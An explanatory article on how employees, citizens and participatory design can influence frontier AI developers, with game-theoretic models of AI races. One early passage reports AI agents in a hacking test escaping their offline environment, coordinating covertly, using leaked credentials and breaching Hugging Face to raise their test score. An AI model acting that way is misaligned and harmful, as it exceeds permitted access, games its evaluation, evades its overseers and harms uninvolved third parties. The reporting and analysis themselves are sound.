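# Collective responses to advanced AI risk: employee and citizen advocacy, participation in AI development, and human-centred design

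## Who can influence AI developers, and the terms used here

Collective responses to advanced AI risk are attempts by employees, citizens and affected groups to change how companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). They include staff petitions and walkouts, street protests, local votes against data centres, public panels that help to write a system's rules, and design methods that start from the people who will use and oversee the system. Most of them aim at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to operating a computer, whereas earlier systems usually did one job. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*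 (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Few companies can pay that, though almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in daily life.

### Advanced AI risk, and why it became a political subject in 2026

Advanced AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from highly capable AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse includes a criminal group using a model to write malicious code, or a novice asking one for help with a pathogen. Accidents can happen without ill intent, such as when a model invents a fact or writes faulty code and an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) acts on the error before anyone can step in.

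Loss of control is harder to define, and two expert groups define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for systems that nobody controls and that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses a broader definition. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel applies the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

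The difference affects how one reads the events of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced and in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The agents turned an internal tool for managing software packages into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They got onto the internet, found exposed login credentials there, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to an OpenAI technical report summarised in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu,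 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face had by then found and contained the intrusion on its own.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the agents as seeking a higher score on the hacking test. Nobody had told them to cheat. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a system acts in pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intended. The UN panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguished misalignment from ordinary error. Greater skill tends to fix ordinary errors, but it makes a system with a bad goal better at pursuing that goal.

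By the stricter definition, this was not loss of control, because people ended the episode and OpenAI deactivated the research model that drove most of it. It comes much closer by the panel's definition, because for some days the agents did things their developer neither wanted nor noticed. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it held that the three conditions researchers had long warned about (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had now occurred together in a real system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged, using evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but that judgement is harder to rely on after July.

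The companies' own accounts of their work had already caused alarm. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be nearing the point of building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Recursive self-improvement is the term for AI systems building more capable AI systems. The 80% figure is Anthropic's own, and writing code is only one part of research, which also requires deciding what is worth trying. Still, the disclosure made the demand for pacing more concrete. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, usually by agreement among developers or states. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support the tools for pacing in a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,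 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Until then, calls for a slowdown had come mainly from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. By late September, 22 countries had declared that AI must stay under human direction. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds of people marched in London in November with Pause AI UK, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. In the US midterm elections that month, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

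Those votes are weak evidence of fear of runaway machines. Critics complain that data centres raise power bills and bring few jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, recalled voters whose anger had no single AI target and who felt that the world was moving out of their control (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). AI became a mass political subject in 2026, but advanced AI risk was only one of the reasons.

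### Advocacy, participation and human-centred design

Advocacy is the attempt to persuade or pressure an AI developer, or a government that can regulate one. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) counts framing an issue, private talks with decision-makers, press campaigns, new organisations, boycotts and strikes as activism. Advocacy should reduce risk by making a dangerous choice less attractive to the company or by winning a rule against it. This requires that someone learns of the danger, enough people object, and the company or legislature gives way. Even then, a rival may continue the work that one company drops. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

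Participation means involving people other than the developers in a system's design, from consulting them to sharing decisions with them. One form is deliberation, in which a selected group learns about an issue, discusses it and then gives its judgement. Participation should reduce risk because affected people know things that developers do not. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of child welfare agencies, which use algorithms to help decide where a child should live and to estimate the risk to the child. Caseworkers, foster families and young people in care can spot a harmful assumption in such a tool before an agency relies on it. They can also question whether the problem needs AI at all, which a team with a product to build seldom does.

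Human-centred design is a development process that starts from users' needs and tests each version with users. Mihalcea and colleagues point to HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, which opened in 2013 with confusing navigation and unexplained insurance terms. They think trials with a varied group of applicants could have revealed these problems. They make the same case about facial recognition, which many police forces adopted although it often performs poorly on darker faces. Their policy paper gives plausible reconstructions of what better design would have prevented, but no measured comparison to support them.

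Design affects the safety of advanced AI through human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, check, override or stop an AI system in use. An overseer who receives an unreadable log, or an alert six days late, has little of that ability. The July breach is a hard case for this approach because it happened in an internal test, before the research model had any customers, and harmed a company that had no part in the test. Trials with users would not have covered it, though a design process for the engineers who monitored the test might have.

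### Arnstein's ladder

Human-centred design can leave every decision with the developer. A company may test a product on thousands of people and learn a great deal from them without giving them any say. Participation also varies in how much say it gives people, and the standard tool for distinguishing the degrees comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen involvement in its urban programmes. Her 1969 paper, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranks schemes on eight rungs by how much power they give people to change the outcome.

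Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs of her ladder as non-participation: manipulation, where officials seat citizens on powerless committees to win their support, and therapy, where officials treat objections as a fault in the people who object. She called the next three tokenism: informing, which is one-way; consultation, which collects views without any promise to act on them; and placation, which gives a few citizens seats but lets officials outvote them. The top three rungs are partnership, where the two sides negotiate and share decisions; delegated power, where citizens hold a majority or a veto; and citizen control, where they run the programme.

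Suppose an agency wants to adopt a child-welfare algorithm. If it holds sessions in which the vendor assures uneasy caseworkers that their doubts come from unfamiliarity with the technology, that is therapy, the second rung. If it surveys caseworkers, foster families and young people in care about what the tool should take into account, and then decides alone, that is consultation, the fourth. If it gives the right to reject the tool to a board on which those groups hold the majority, that is delegated power, the seventh.

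Frontier developers' disclosures usually sit low on Arnstein's ladder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Readers learn the plan but gain no power over it, so publishing a framework is informing, the third rung. The ladder measures only power. A board with a full veto can still make a bad decision if its members lack the facts or the time to judge a technical hazard, and a well-run consultation can sometimes improve a product more than a badly run partnership.

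### Who acts, and what a developer depends on

Frontier developers have several groups trying to influence them: their employees, users and shareholders, as well as voters and the communities that AI projects affect. Each group gets its influence from something the developer needs.

Most accounts of who can influence AI developers start with staff, because skilled people are scarce. The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation one objects to: exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change it). Complaints are harder to ignore when staff might leave. Belfield opens with advice from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers should "vote with their feet", and cites press reports of salaries between $300,000 and $500,000 for AI specialists with little or no industry experience. He borrows a definition of bargaining power as the ability to make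 disagreement costly for the other side while bearing or avoiding one's own costs. Engineers have this power because the company's products need constant upkeep. But Belfield was writing in 2020. If models now write most of a developer's code, losing one engineer may hurt the company less than it did then, although the few people who direct the research may matter more.

AI researchers also have influence as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. Such networks persuade governments most easily, on the research that Belfield summarises, when:

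- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers;
- the problem is technical and comes with respected data;
- policy is still at an early or technocratic stage;
- the experts are credible and more united than their opponents.

He expected the window to narrow as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became partisan. After an election in which data centres were a campaign issue, the fourth condition looks weaker than it did in 2020.

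Users and customers can reduce a developer's revenue by cancelling a subscription or choosing another supplier. Belfield argues that this puts more pressure on companies selling to the public than on those selling to other firms. Shareholders can also exert influence by voting, questioning the directors or selling their shares. That group grew on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the US stock market after raising about $81 billion, as the Arabic-language El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported. About thirty people protested in New York that day and roughly three times as many outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, where one group called for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement.

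Demonstrations of that size affect a company's reputation rather than directly costing it money. Reputation matters to a developer mainly because recruits, customers and lawmakers act on it.

Law can stop a release. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with US export controls, and government officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. Citizens can influence the law through elections, lobbying and the courts. US labour law also protects employees who engage in concerted activity, meaning two or more employees acting together over working conditions.

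People with no connection to an AI company can obstruct it by opposing its data centres. Frontier models need very large data centres, which need land, power and local consent. In a Gallup survey of May 2026, cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A town that refuses a data centre still cannot decide what the company trains, and analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states.

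### What each kind of evidence can show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may mean the harm comes first. People who campaign against a developer or design a public panel face much the same dilemma, and what they can learn depends on the kind of evidence they have.

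Theory, including economists' mathematical models, shows what follows if people have certain aims and information. It can explain why a company that wants to slow down keeps going, but it cannot establish that real companies fit its assumptions. Case histories describe what real companies did. In 2018, for example, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military AI contract, and two months later Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but it does not show what Google would have done without it. Case histories also seldom cover campaigns that failed quietly. Legal texts set out what an employee or shareholder may do, but not how often people risk doing it or how a court will rule in a new situation.

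Survey results depend on the question asked. In an NBC exit poll at the 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Mills reported that Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal studied what drove people's votes, told a panel that AI came last, at 1%. Both figures may be sound, since a voter can rate AI as a major factor and still name the cost of living when only one answer is allowed.

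Experiments give the best evidence of cause. Researchers assign people at random to different conditions, or train otherwise identical models with and without public input, and compare the results. But experiments are removed from practice, since a volunteer in a one-hour study works without a deadline or an employer, and a company is free to ignore the result. In field studies, researchers record what happens where people build or use AI systems under ordinary budgets and pressures. They can observe things that experiments leave out, such as a manager shelving users' suggestions. But the organisations that let researchers in are probably more open than others, and there is rarely a similar project without participation for comparison.

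## Why one company, engineer or citizen cannot slow a race alone

### Why competition lowers spending on safety

A company that sells a dangerous product usually loses money, because customers leave, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argue that each of these pressures is weaker on an AI developer. Buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, and often neither can its developer, because failures are hard to predict. Many of the people harmed are not customers, such as defendants whose risk a court scores with biased software. A large accident could cause more damage than the company or its insurer could pay for. Regulators struggle to keep up with the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.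 So even a developer with no rivals would probably spend less on safety than the public would want.

Competition makes the shortfall worse. If several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains the most, one of them can move ahead by dropping some of its testing. The others then cut their own testing to catch up. They end up ranked much as before, but all of them are building riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and they think it could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulators and courts have made cutting corners expensive for them.

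This reasoning holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may not be the case. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers do better than first movers.

Askell and colleagues set out the choice as a table, with letters for the payoffs. The version below replaces the letters with invented numbers. Each cell gives the company's payoff first and its rival's second.

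| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company that rushes gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes. Both companies therefore rush and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by both being careful. Trusting the rival does not change this. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p on average, while rushing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Rushing is therefore worth exactly 1 more, whatever p is.

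Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else.

- **High trust:** each company thinks it likelier that the other will be careful, so p rises.
- **Shared upside:** joint care pays more than 3.
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone gets more than 0.
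- **Low advantage:** a company that rushes alone gets less than 4.
- **Shared downside:** joint rushing pays less than 1.

If customers learn to tell which system skipped its tests and move to the careful company, the payoff for rushing alone might fall from 4 to 2. Rushing then has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, where p is the chance that the rival will be careful, and being careful is the better choice once p passes one half. The best choice now depends on how far each company trusts the other, and changing any other payoff in favour of care reduces how much trust they need. For example, if the payoff for joint care rises from 3 to 4, being careful is better once p passes one third.

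Real companies can cut safety work by degrees, sometimes without meaning to, and a rival may be unable to tell whether they have. But companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to cooperate than a single choice does. Askell and colleagues also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can help to make it true.

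### A race between teams that know nobody's capability

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how safe the winner's AI would be in such a race. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and has a random capability between 0 and μ. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

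The larger μ is, the more capability matters. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins regardless of its precautions, but when μ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

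In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers trimming its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(ne). Precautions cannot go above 1, so the full result is:

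s = min(1, μ/(ne)), and the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1, this gives:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Precautions (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Adding three teams raises the risk from 0.5 to 0.8, while halving the enmity between two teams removes it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging projects, sharing discoveries and building trust.

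The effect of one team acting alone follows from Armstrong and colleagues' rules, though they did not calculate it. If one of the two hostile teams in the top row adopts full precautions while the other keeps its precautions at 0.5, the careful team wins only if its capability beats its rival's by more than half the possible range, which happens one time in eight. The risk of disaster falls only from 0.5 to about 0.44. With five hostile teams, a lone careful team wins about one race in 16,000, and the risk stays at about 0.8.

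These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The zero in the bottom row depends on the assumption that a fully careful team cannot cause a disaster. The table also shows the safest of the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues study, in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams know their own capability, or everyone's, the risk with two hostile teams and μ = 1 rises from a half to two-thirds. A leader who can see that a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. The no-information case seemed realistic to Armstrong and colleagues in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It seems less realistic now that developers publish test scores with each new model.

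### Letters and verified agreements

If the payoff for rushing alone is 4, the table is a prisoner's dilemma, and each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. If that payoff is 2, it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and each side prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to rush if the other rushes. In the assurance game, both sides being careful and both sides rushing are stable outcomes, and the difficulty is reaching the first, which is better for both.

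*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of winning, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with a probability x below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller.

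Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the countries put c at 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they put it at 3, they are in an assurance game, even though the technology is the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a letter in which engineers promise restraint achieves little, because a company that believed the promise would still do better by rushing. An agreement works only if it changes the payoffs. In the table above, a company gains 1 by rushing, so a penalty of more than 1 would deter it if every breach were caught. If inspectors caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 2. In an assurance game, verification can be enough without penalties, because a company that sees its rival holding back would prefer to do the same. A letter can also help there by showing each company that people in the other want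 restraint, although executives, not the signatories, make the decision.

A letter from experts can also work by persuading decision-makers that the danger, c, is larger than they thought. Abraham and colleagues optimistically assume that both countries share the same estimate of the danger. A company that thinks the danger is trivial will race whatever its rivals promise.

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 staff letter, appears to describe a prisoner's dilemma. It said that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording. His support is a reason to think that OpenAI would join a binding agreement. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without one, since a company that meant to race could support the same letter without changing its plans.

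Repeated rounds can help sustain an agreement, because a side that breaks it today can expect retaliation later. But Abraham and colleagues note that a race to general AI can end in any round, after which retaliation is no longer possible. When a breakthrough in a given round is unlikely, countries mostly compare the steady returns they would get if all kept a normal pace with those they would get if all accelerated, and restraint can last if the normal pace brings higher returns. When a breakthrough is likely, the prize for being first outweighs these returns. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while the breakthrough still looks distant, which is also when the fewest people see a need for one.

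Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model companies with more reason to hold back. Two firms each choose a speed, from a full stop to a sprint, and can change it at any time. Safety, meaning the state of protective research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate slower than a sprint. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level of safety, a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good could happen at any time. The paper mainly studies stable outcomes in which firms respond only to the current position. Racing is the only such outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At risk levels in between, the firms could settle into either.

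Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also imply that both firms would profit from pacing together only if the yearly chance of disaster from racing exceeds the yearly profit growth that pacing gives up. If two firms sprinting together would raise their profits by 10% a year, and safety moves at half their top speed, the threshold is about 5% a year. Each firm must also have no reason to pull ahead by itself.

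In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can have some effect alone. A firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid a disaster, which would end the rival's profits too. But this works only if firms can see each other's progress. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities until release can build a long lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see. Developers revise their plans all the time, so the case for openness about internal models seems stronger.

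### Free riders

Citizens who want a slowdown have a collective action problem of their own. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), de Neufville summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum. They ask whether individual and group interests coincide, and whether one actor or many must contribute. They also ask whether a supplier can keep a good from people who have not paid, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Protection from an AI disaster would reach everyone, including people who did nothing to help prevent one.

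The economist Mancur Olson explained the consequence in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a slowdown is worth $1,000 to each of 100,000 people. A day's march costs each person $50 in time and fares, and each marcher raises the chance of success by one in 100,000. If everyone marches, success is certain and each person is $950 better off. But someone deciding only whether to march herself would spend $50 to raise her expected benefit by one cent, and if the others succeed without her, she gets the slowdown free. Olson concluded that large groups with a common interest usually fail to pursue it unless they compel their members or reward those who take part.

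Small groups cooperate more easily because each member has more at stake and the others notice who doesn't contribute. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix, 2020) similarly advises attempting cooperation in smaller groups, when it requires little sacrifice and people think failure is likely to be serious. Votes on a local data centre fit this pattern because the neighbours expect higher power bills themselves, the electorate is small and voting takes an hour. Organising people to slightly lower the chance of a global disaster is much harder. Olson's argument also implies that developers have an advantage, since a few companies with billions at stake can easily pay for lobbyists.

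The argument explains low turnout better than it explains why anyone turns up. Some people march out of principle or because their friends are going, and neither motive depends on expecting to change the result.

An engineer belongs to a smaller group than a citizen does but has more to lose. One resignation seldom stops a project, and the person who resigns bears the consequences alone. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining), because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained most effectively. If the researchers most worried about safety resign one at a time, the company loses its critics and may feel little pressure. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, keeps such people inside for longer and gives voice time to work. A credible threat that many will leave together combines exit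 and voice, but it requires organisation, which free riding undermines.

### Two explanations of AI activism

Workers and researchers have nevertheless won some disputes. Belfield offers two explanations, each with five conditions. The first lists the conditions under which an epistemic community persuades governments. The second, taken from research on unions, lists those under which staff win disputes with management. The table shows whether he thinks each condition held in 2020, and what past disputes should look like if each explanation is right.

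| Condition for success | Did it hold in 2020? | What the cases should show |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert community** | | |
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Yes | More success soon after a new capability or incident |
| Experts have access to decision-makers | Yes | More success when signatories also meet ministers or executives |
| The problem is technical, with respected data | Mostly; no data on autonomous weapons in use | More success on measured faults, such as bias, than on harms still to come |
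| Policy is at an early or technocratic stage | Yes | Less success once parties have taken sides |
| Experts are credible and more united than opponents | Fairly | Failure when well-known researchers disagree in public |
| **Bargaining power** | | |
| The product needs upkeep and depends on public goodwill | Yes | Consumer companies give way sooner than firms with a few large clients |
| The structure of bargaining favours staff | No; few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Failure when staff cannot speak publicly |
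| Production depends on skilled staff who are hard to replace | Yes | Researchers win more often than contractors |
| Demand for staff exceeds supply | Yes | Fewer wins as more people train for the work |
| Staff are committed to acting together | Fairly | More success with many signatures and a believable threat to leave |

Most of the conditions held at once in 2020, so it is impossible to tell from that period's successes which conditions mattered. Belfield also set no thresholds, so a determined reader could make most outcomes fit. The two explanations do predict different results in some cases. If employees succeed because of their expertise, academics outside the company should do about as well, and both groups should do best on technical questions. If employees succeed because of their bargaining power, they should also win on matters in which they have no special expertise, such as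 how the company handles sexual harassment.

Belfield adds the political science idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed for a change. When he wrote, he saw employees, managers and the government as three such players on military AI. Few leading US companies were building autonomous weapons, and employees could keep it that way by refusing. Slowing a race is different because frontier developers are already building more capable models. Employees who want that to stop need a change, which their managers and the government can block.

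### A careless rival, other countries and automated research

Critics of a voluntary slowdown object that it would hand the lead to the least careful company, and this can happen in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose that μ = 1, and that one team always takes precautions of 0.2 while the other takes 0.6. The risk of disaster is about 0.73. If the careful team moves to full precautions, the risk rises to about 0.78, because that team now wins only one race in fifty. In this model, an employee campaign that succeeded only at the more careful company could make the world less safe.

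Whether one company can slow a race alone depends partly on the size of its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger comes from the most capable system in existence, so a trailing company adds none until it catches up. A leader six months ahead could pause for about that long before anyone passed it, and could use the time to seek an agreement. Staff at the leading company therefore have more influence over the danger than staff at a company in third place. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful about uneven races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a situation they call Subversion, in which the leading state fears catastrophe and pauses, while the state behind sees a small chance to overtake and races. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, said OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project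 that came close to general AI first, but it made no such promise about a careless project.

The same objection applies between countries. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a ban by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They distinguish a lone moratorium from a joint one, which they argue can serve both states' interests if each fears losing control of AI enough. They assume racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Even so, they say the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

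Governments may also have little wish to restrain their own companies. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on international political economy theory, according to which states often have more reason to rely on powerful corporations than to constrain them. She argues that some AI workers are geopolitical actors. If so, employees in several countries could press for restraint that their governments would not propose, although engineers' freedom to protest varies greatly between countries.

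Automation threatens the bargaining explanation most directly. Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow, and was unsure whether demand would keep pace. He did not consider that AI might do much of the work. If it did, most of the staff's power would rest with the few people who direct the research. Olson's reasoning suggests that such a small group would be easier to organise, but its members would also have the most money and status to lose, and management would know who they were. Experts outside the companies would keep whatever influence they have over governments, because it does not depend on their being hard to replace.

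## Arguments for and against bringing more people into AI development

Engineers can put pressure on an AI company because it needs their skills, and recognised experts can do so because governments listen to them. Most people affected by AI have neither advantage, so anyone who wants to bring them into development has to explain why a company should include them. Supporters give three reasons. Affected people know things that developers do not. People who think differently make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when they pool their judgements. And people have a right to a say in decisions that shape their lives, even if this doesn't improve the product.

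Supporters of bringing more people into AI development often call it "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider access to AI tools, wider involvement in building them, wider sharing of the profits, and public influence over how AI is governed. These can occur separately. For example, a company can give everyone a free chatbot and still make every decision itself. The dispute over inclusion is mainly about building and governing AI.

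### What affected people know

When technology companies consult people, they usually ask whether a product is easy to use and seldom whether it fits those people's values, according to Data & Society (2023), a US research institute. The people a product affects most are often not its users. Customer research on a crime-prediction tool, for example, will cover the police officers who use it but miss the residents of the streets it flags, who never see it.

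Sharvari Bondre, writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes a study of job placement in Danish municipalities, where data scientists arrived expecting to build an algorithm that profiled individual jobseekers. The caseworkers thought the problem was contradictions within the organisation, which a better profile would not fix. In another project, activists who record killings of women helped researchers decide what should count as feminicide before anyone built a model to find cases.

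Supporters chose both examples, and neither includes a comparison with a team that only interviewed people well. The knowledge argument also doesn't justify giving anyone a vote, since a company could get much the same information by hiring a former caseworker. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point out that if better results are the only reason for including people, any other method that gets better results can replace them. How much outsiders know also depends on the hazard. A nurse knows which alarms her ward ignores, but she probably can't tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

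### When different mistakes cancel out

Suppose several people guess a number and the group's answer is the average of their guesses. Measure each error as the square of the distance from the true value. The diversity prediction theorem then holds exactly:

group error = average individual error − spread of the guesses

The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's own answer. In the table the true value is 10.

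| Guesses | Group's answer | Average individual error | Spread | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 16 | 11 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 1 |
| 15, 16, 17 | 16 | 36.7 | 0.7 | 36 |
| 8, 9, 28 | 15 | 109.7 | 84.7 | 25 |

In the top row the individual errors are 4, 1 and 36, which average 13.7. The guesses are 3, 2 and 5 away from the group's answer, so the spread is (9 + 4 + 25)/3, or 12.7. The group error is the difference, 1. Two people guessed too low and one too high, so their mistakes largely cancelled. In the middle row everyone guessed too high by a similar amount, so averaging did not help.

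The bottom row changes one guess from 16 to 28. The spread rises nearly sevenfold, but the group does much worse. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, warns against treating spread as a benefit by itself, because adding variety usually changes the average individual error too. Reducing the average individual error is safer, because the group's error can never exceed it.

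Averaging doesn't always beat the best individual either. In the top row, the person who guessed 9 did exactly as well as the group. Averaging is useful mainly when nobody can tell in advance who the best guesser is.

A team of engineers with similar training might all underestimate how often a model gives a wrong drug dose. Outsiders would improve the estimate if they overestimated the rate, but not by too much. But the theorem applies only where there is a true value to estimate, so it cannot help a group decide what a model should refuse to discuss.

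### The Hong–Page theorem and Thompson's critique

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team picked at random from a varied pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the best ones. Page used similar reasoning in *Making the Difference* to argue that companies with diverse employees often perform best.

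In their model, a solver is a rule that takes a proposed solution and returns one at least as good. Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

- Solver 1 improves A to B, and C to D.
- Solver 2 improves B to C.
- Solver 3 improves A to B.

Each solver leaves every other solution unchanged. If all four starting points are equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two about 0.69 each. Ten copies of solver 1 still average 0.75, because they all get stuck at B. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D. Starting from A, solver 1 moves to B, then solver 2 moves to C, then solver 1 moves to D.

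The general theorem depends on drawing large teams from an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) explains this with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* Each face represents one of six distinct solvers. Fifty random throws will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and the fifty best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one, which by assumption sometimes fails, so the random team does better.

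Thompson objects that the conclusion restates the assumptions, and that it doesn't apply to hiring because a company can't choose among thousands of clones of each applicant. Ten human painters would divide up a house, instead of all painting the same wall as ten copies of one algorithm would. She also found a mistake in the published theorem. If two solutions are equally good, a group can go back and forth between them and never reach the best one. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes this.

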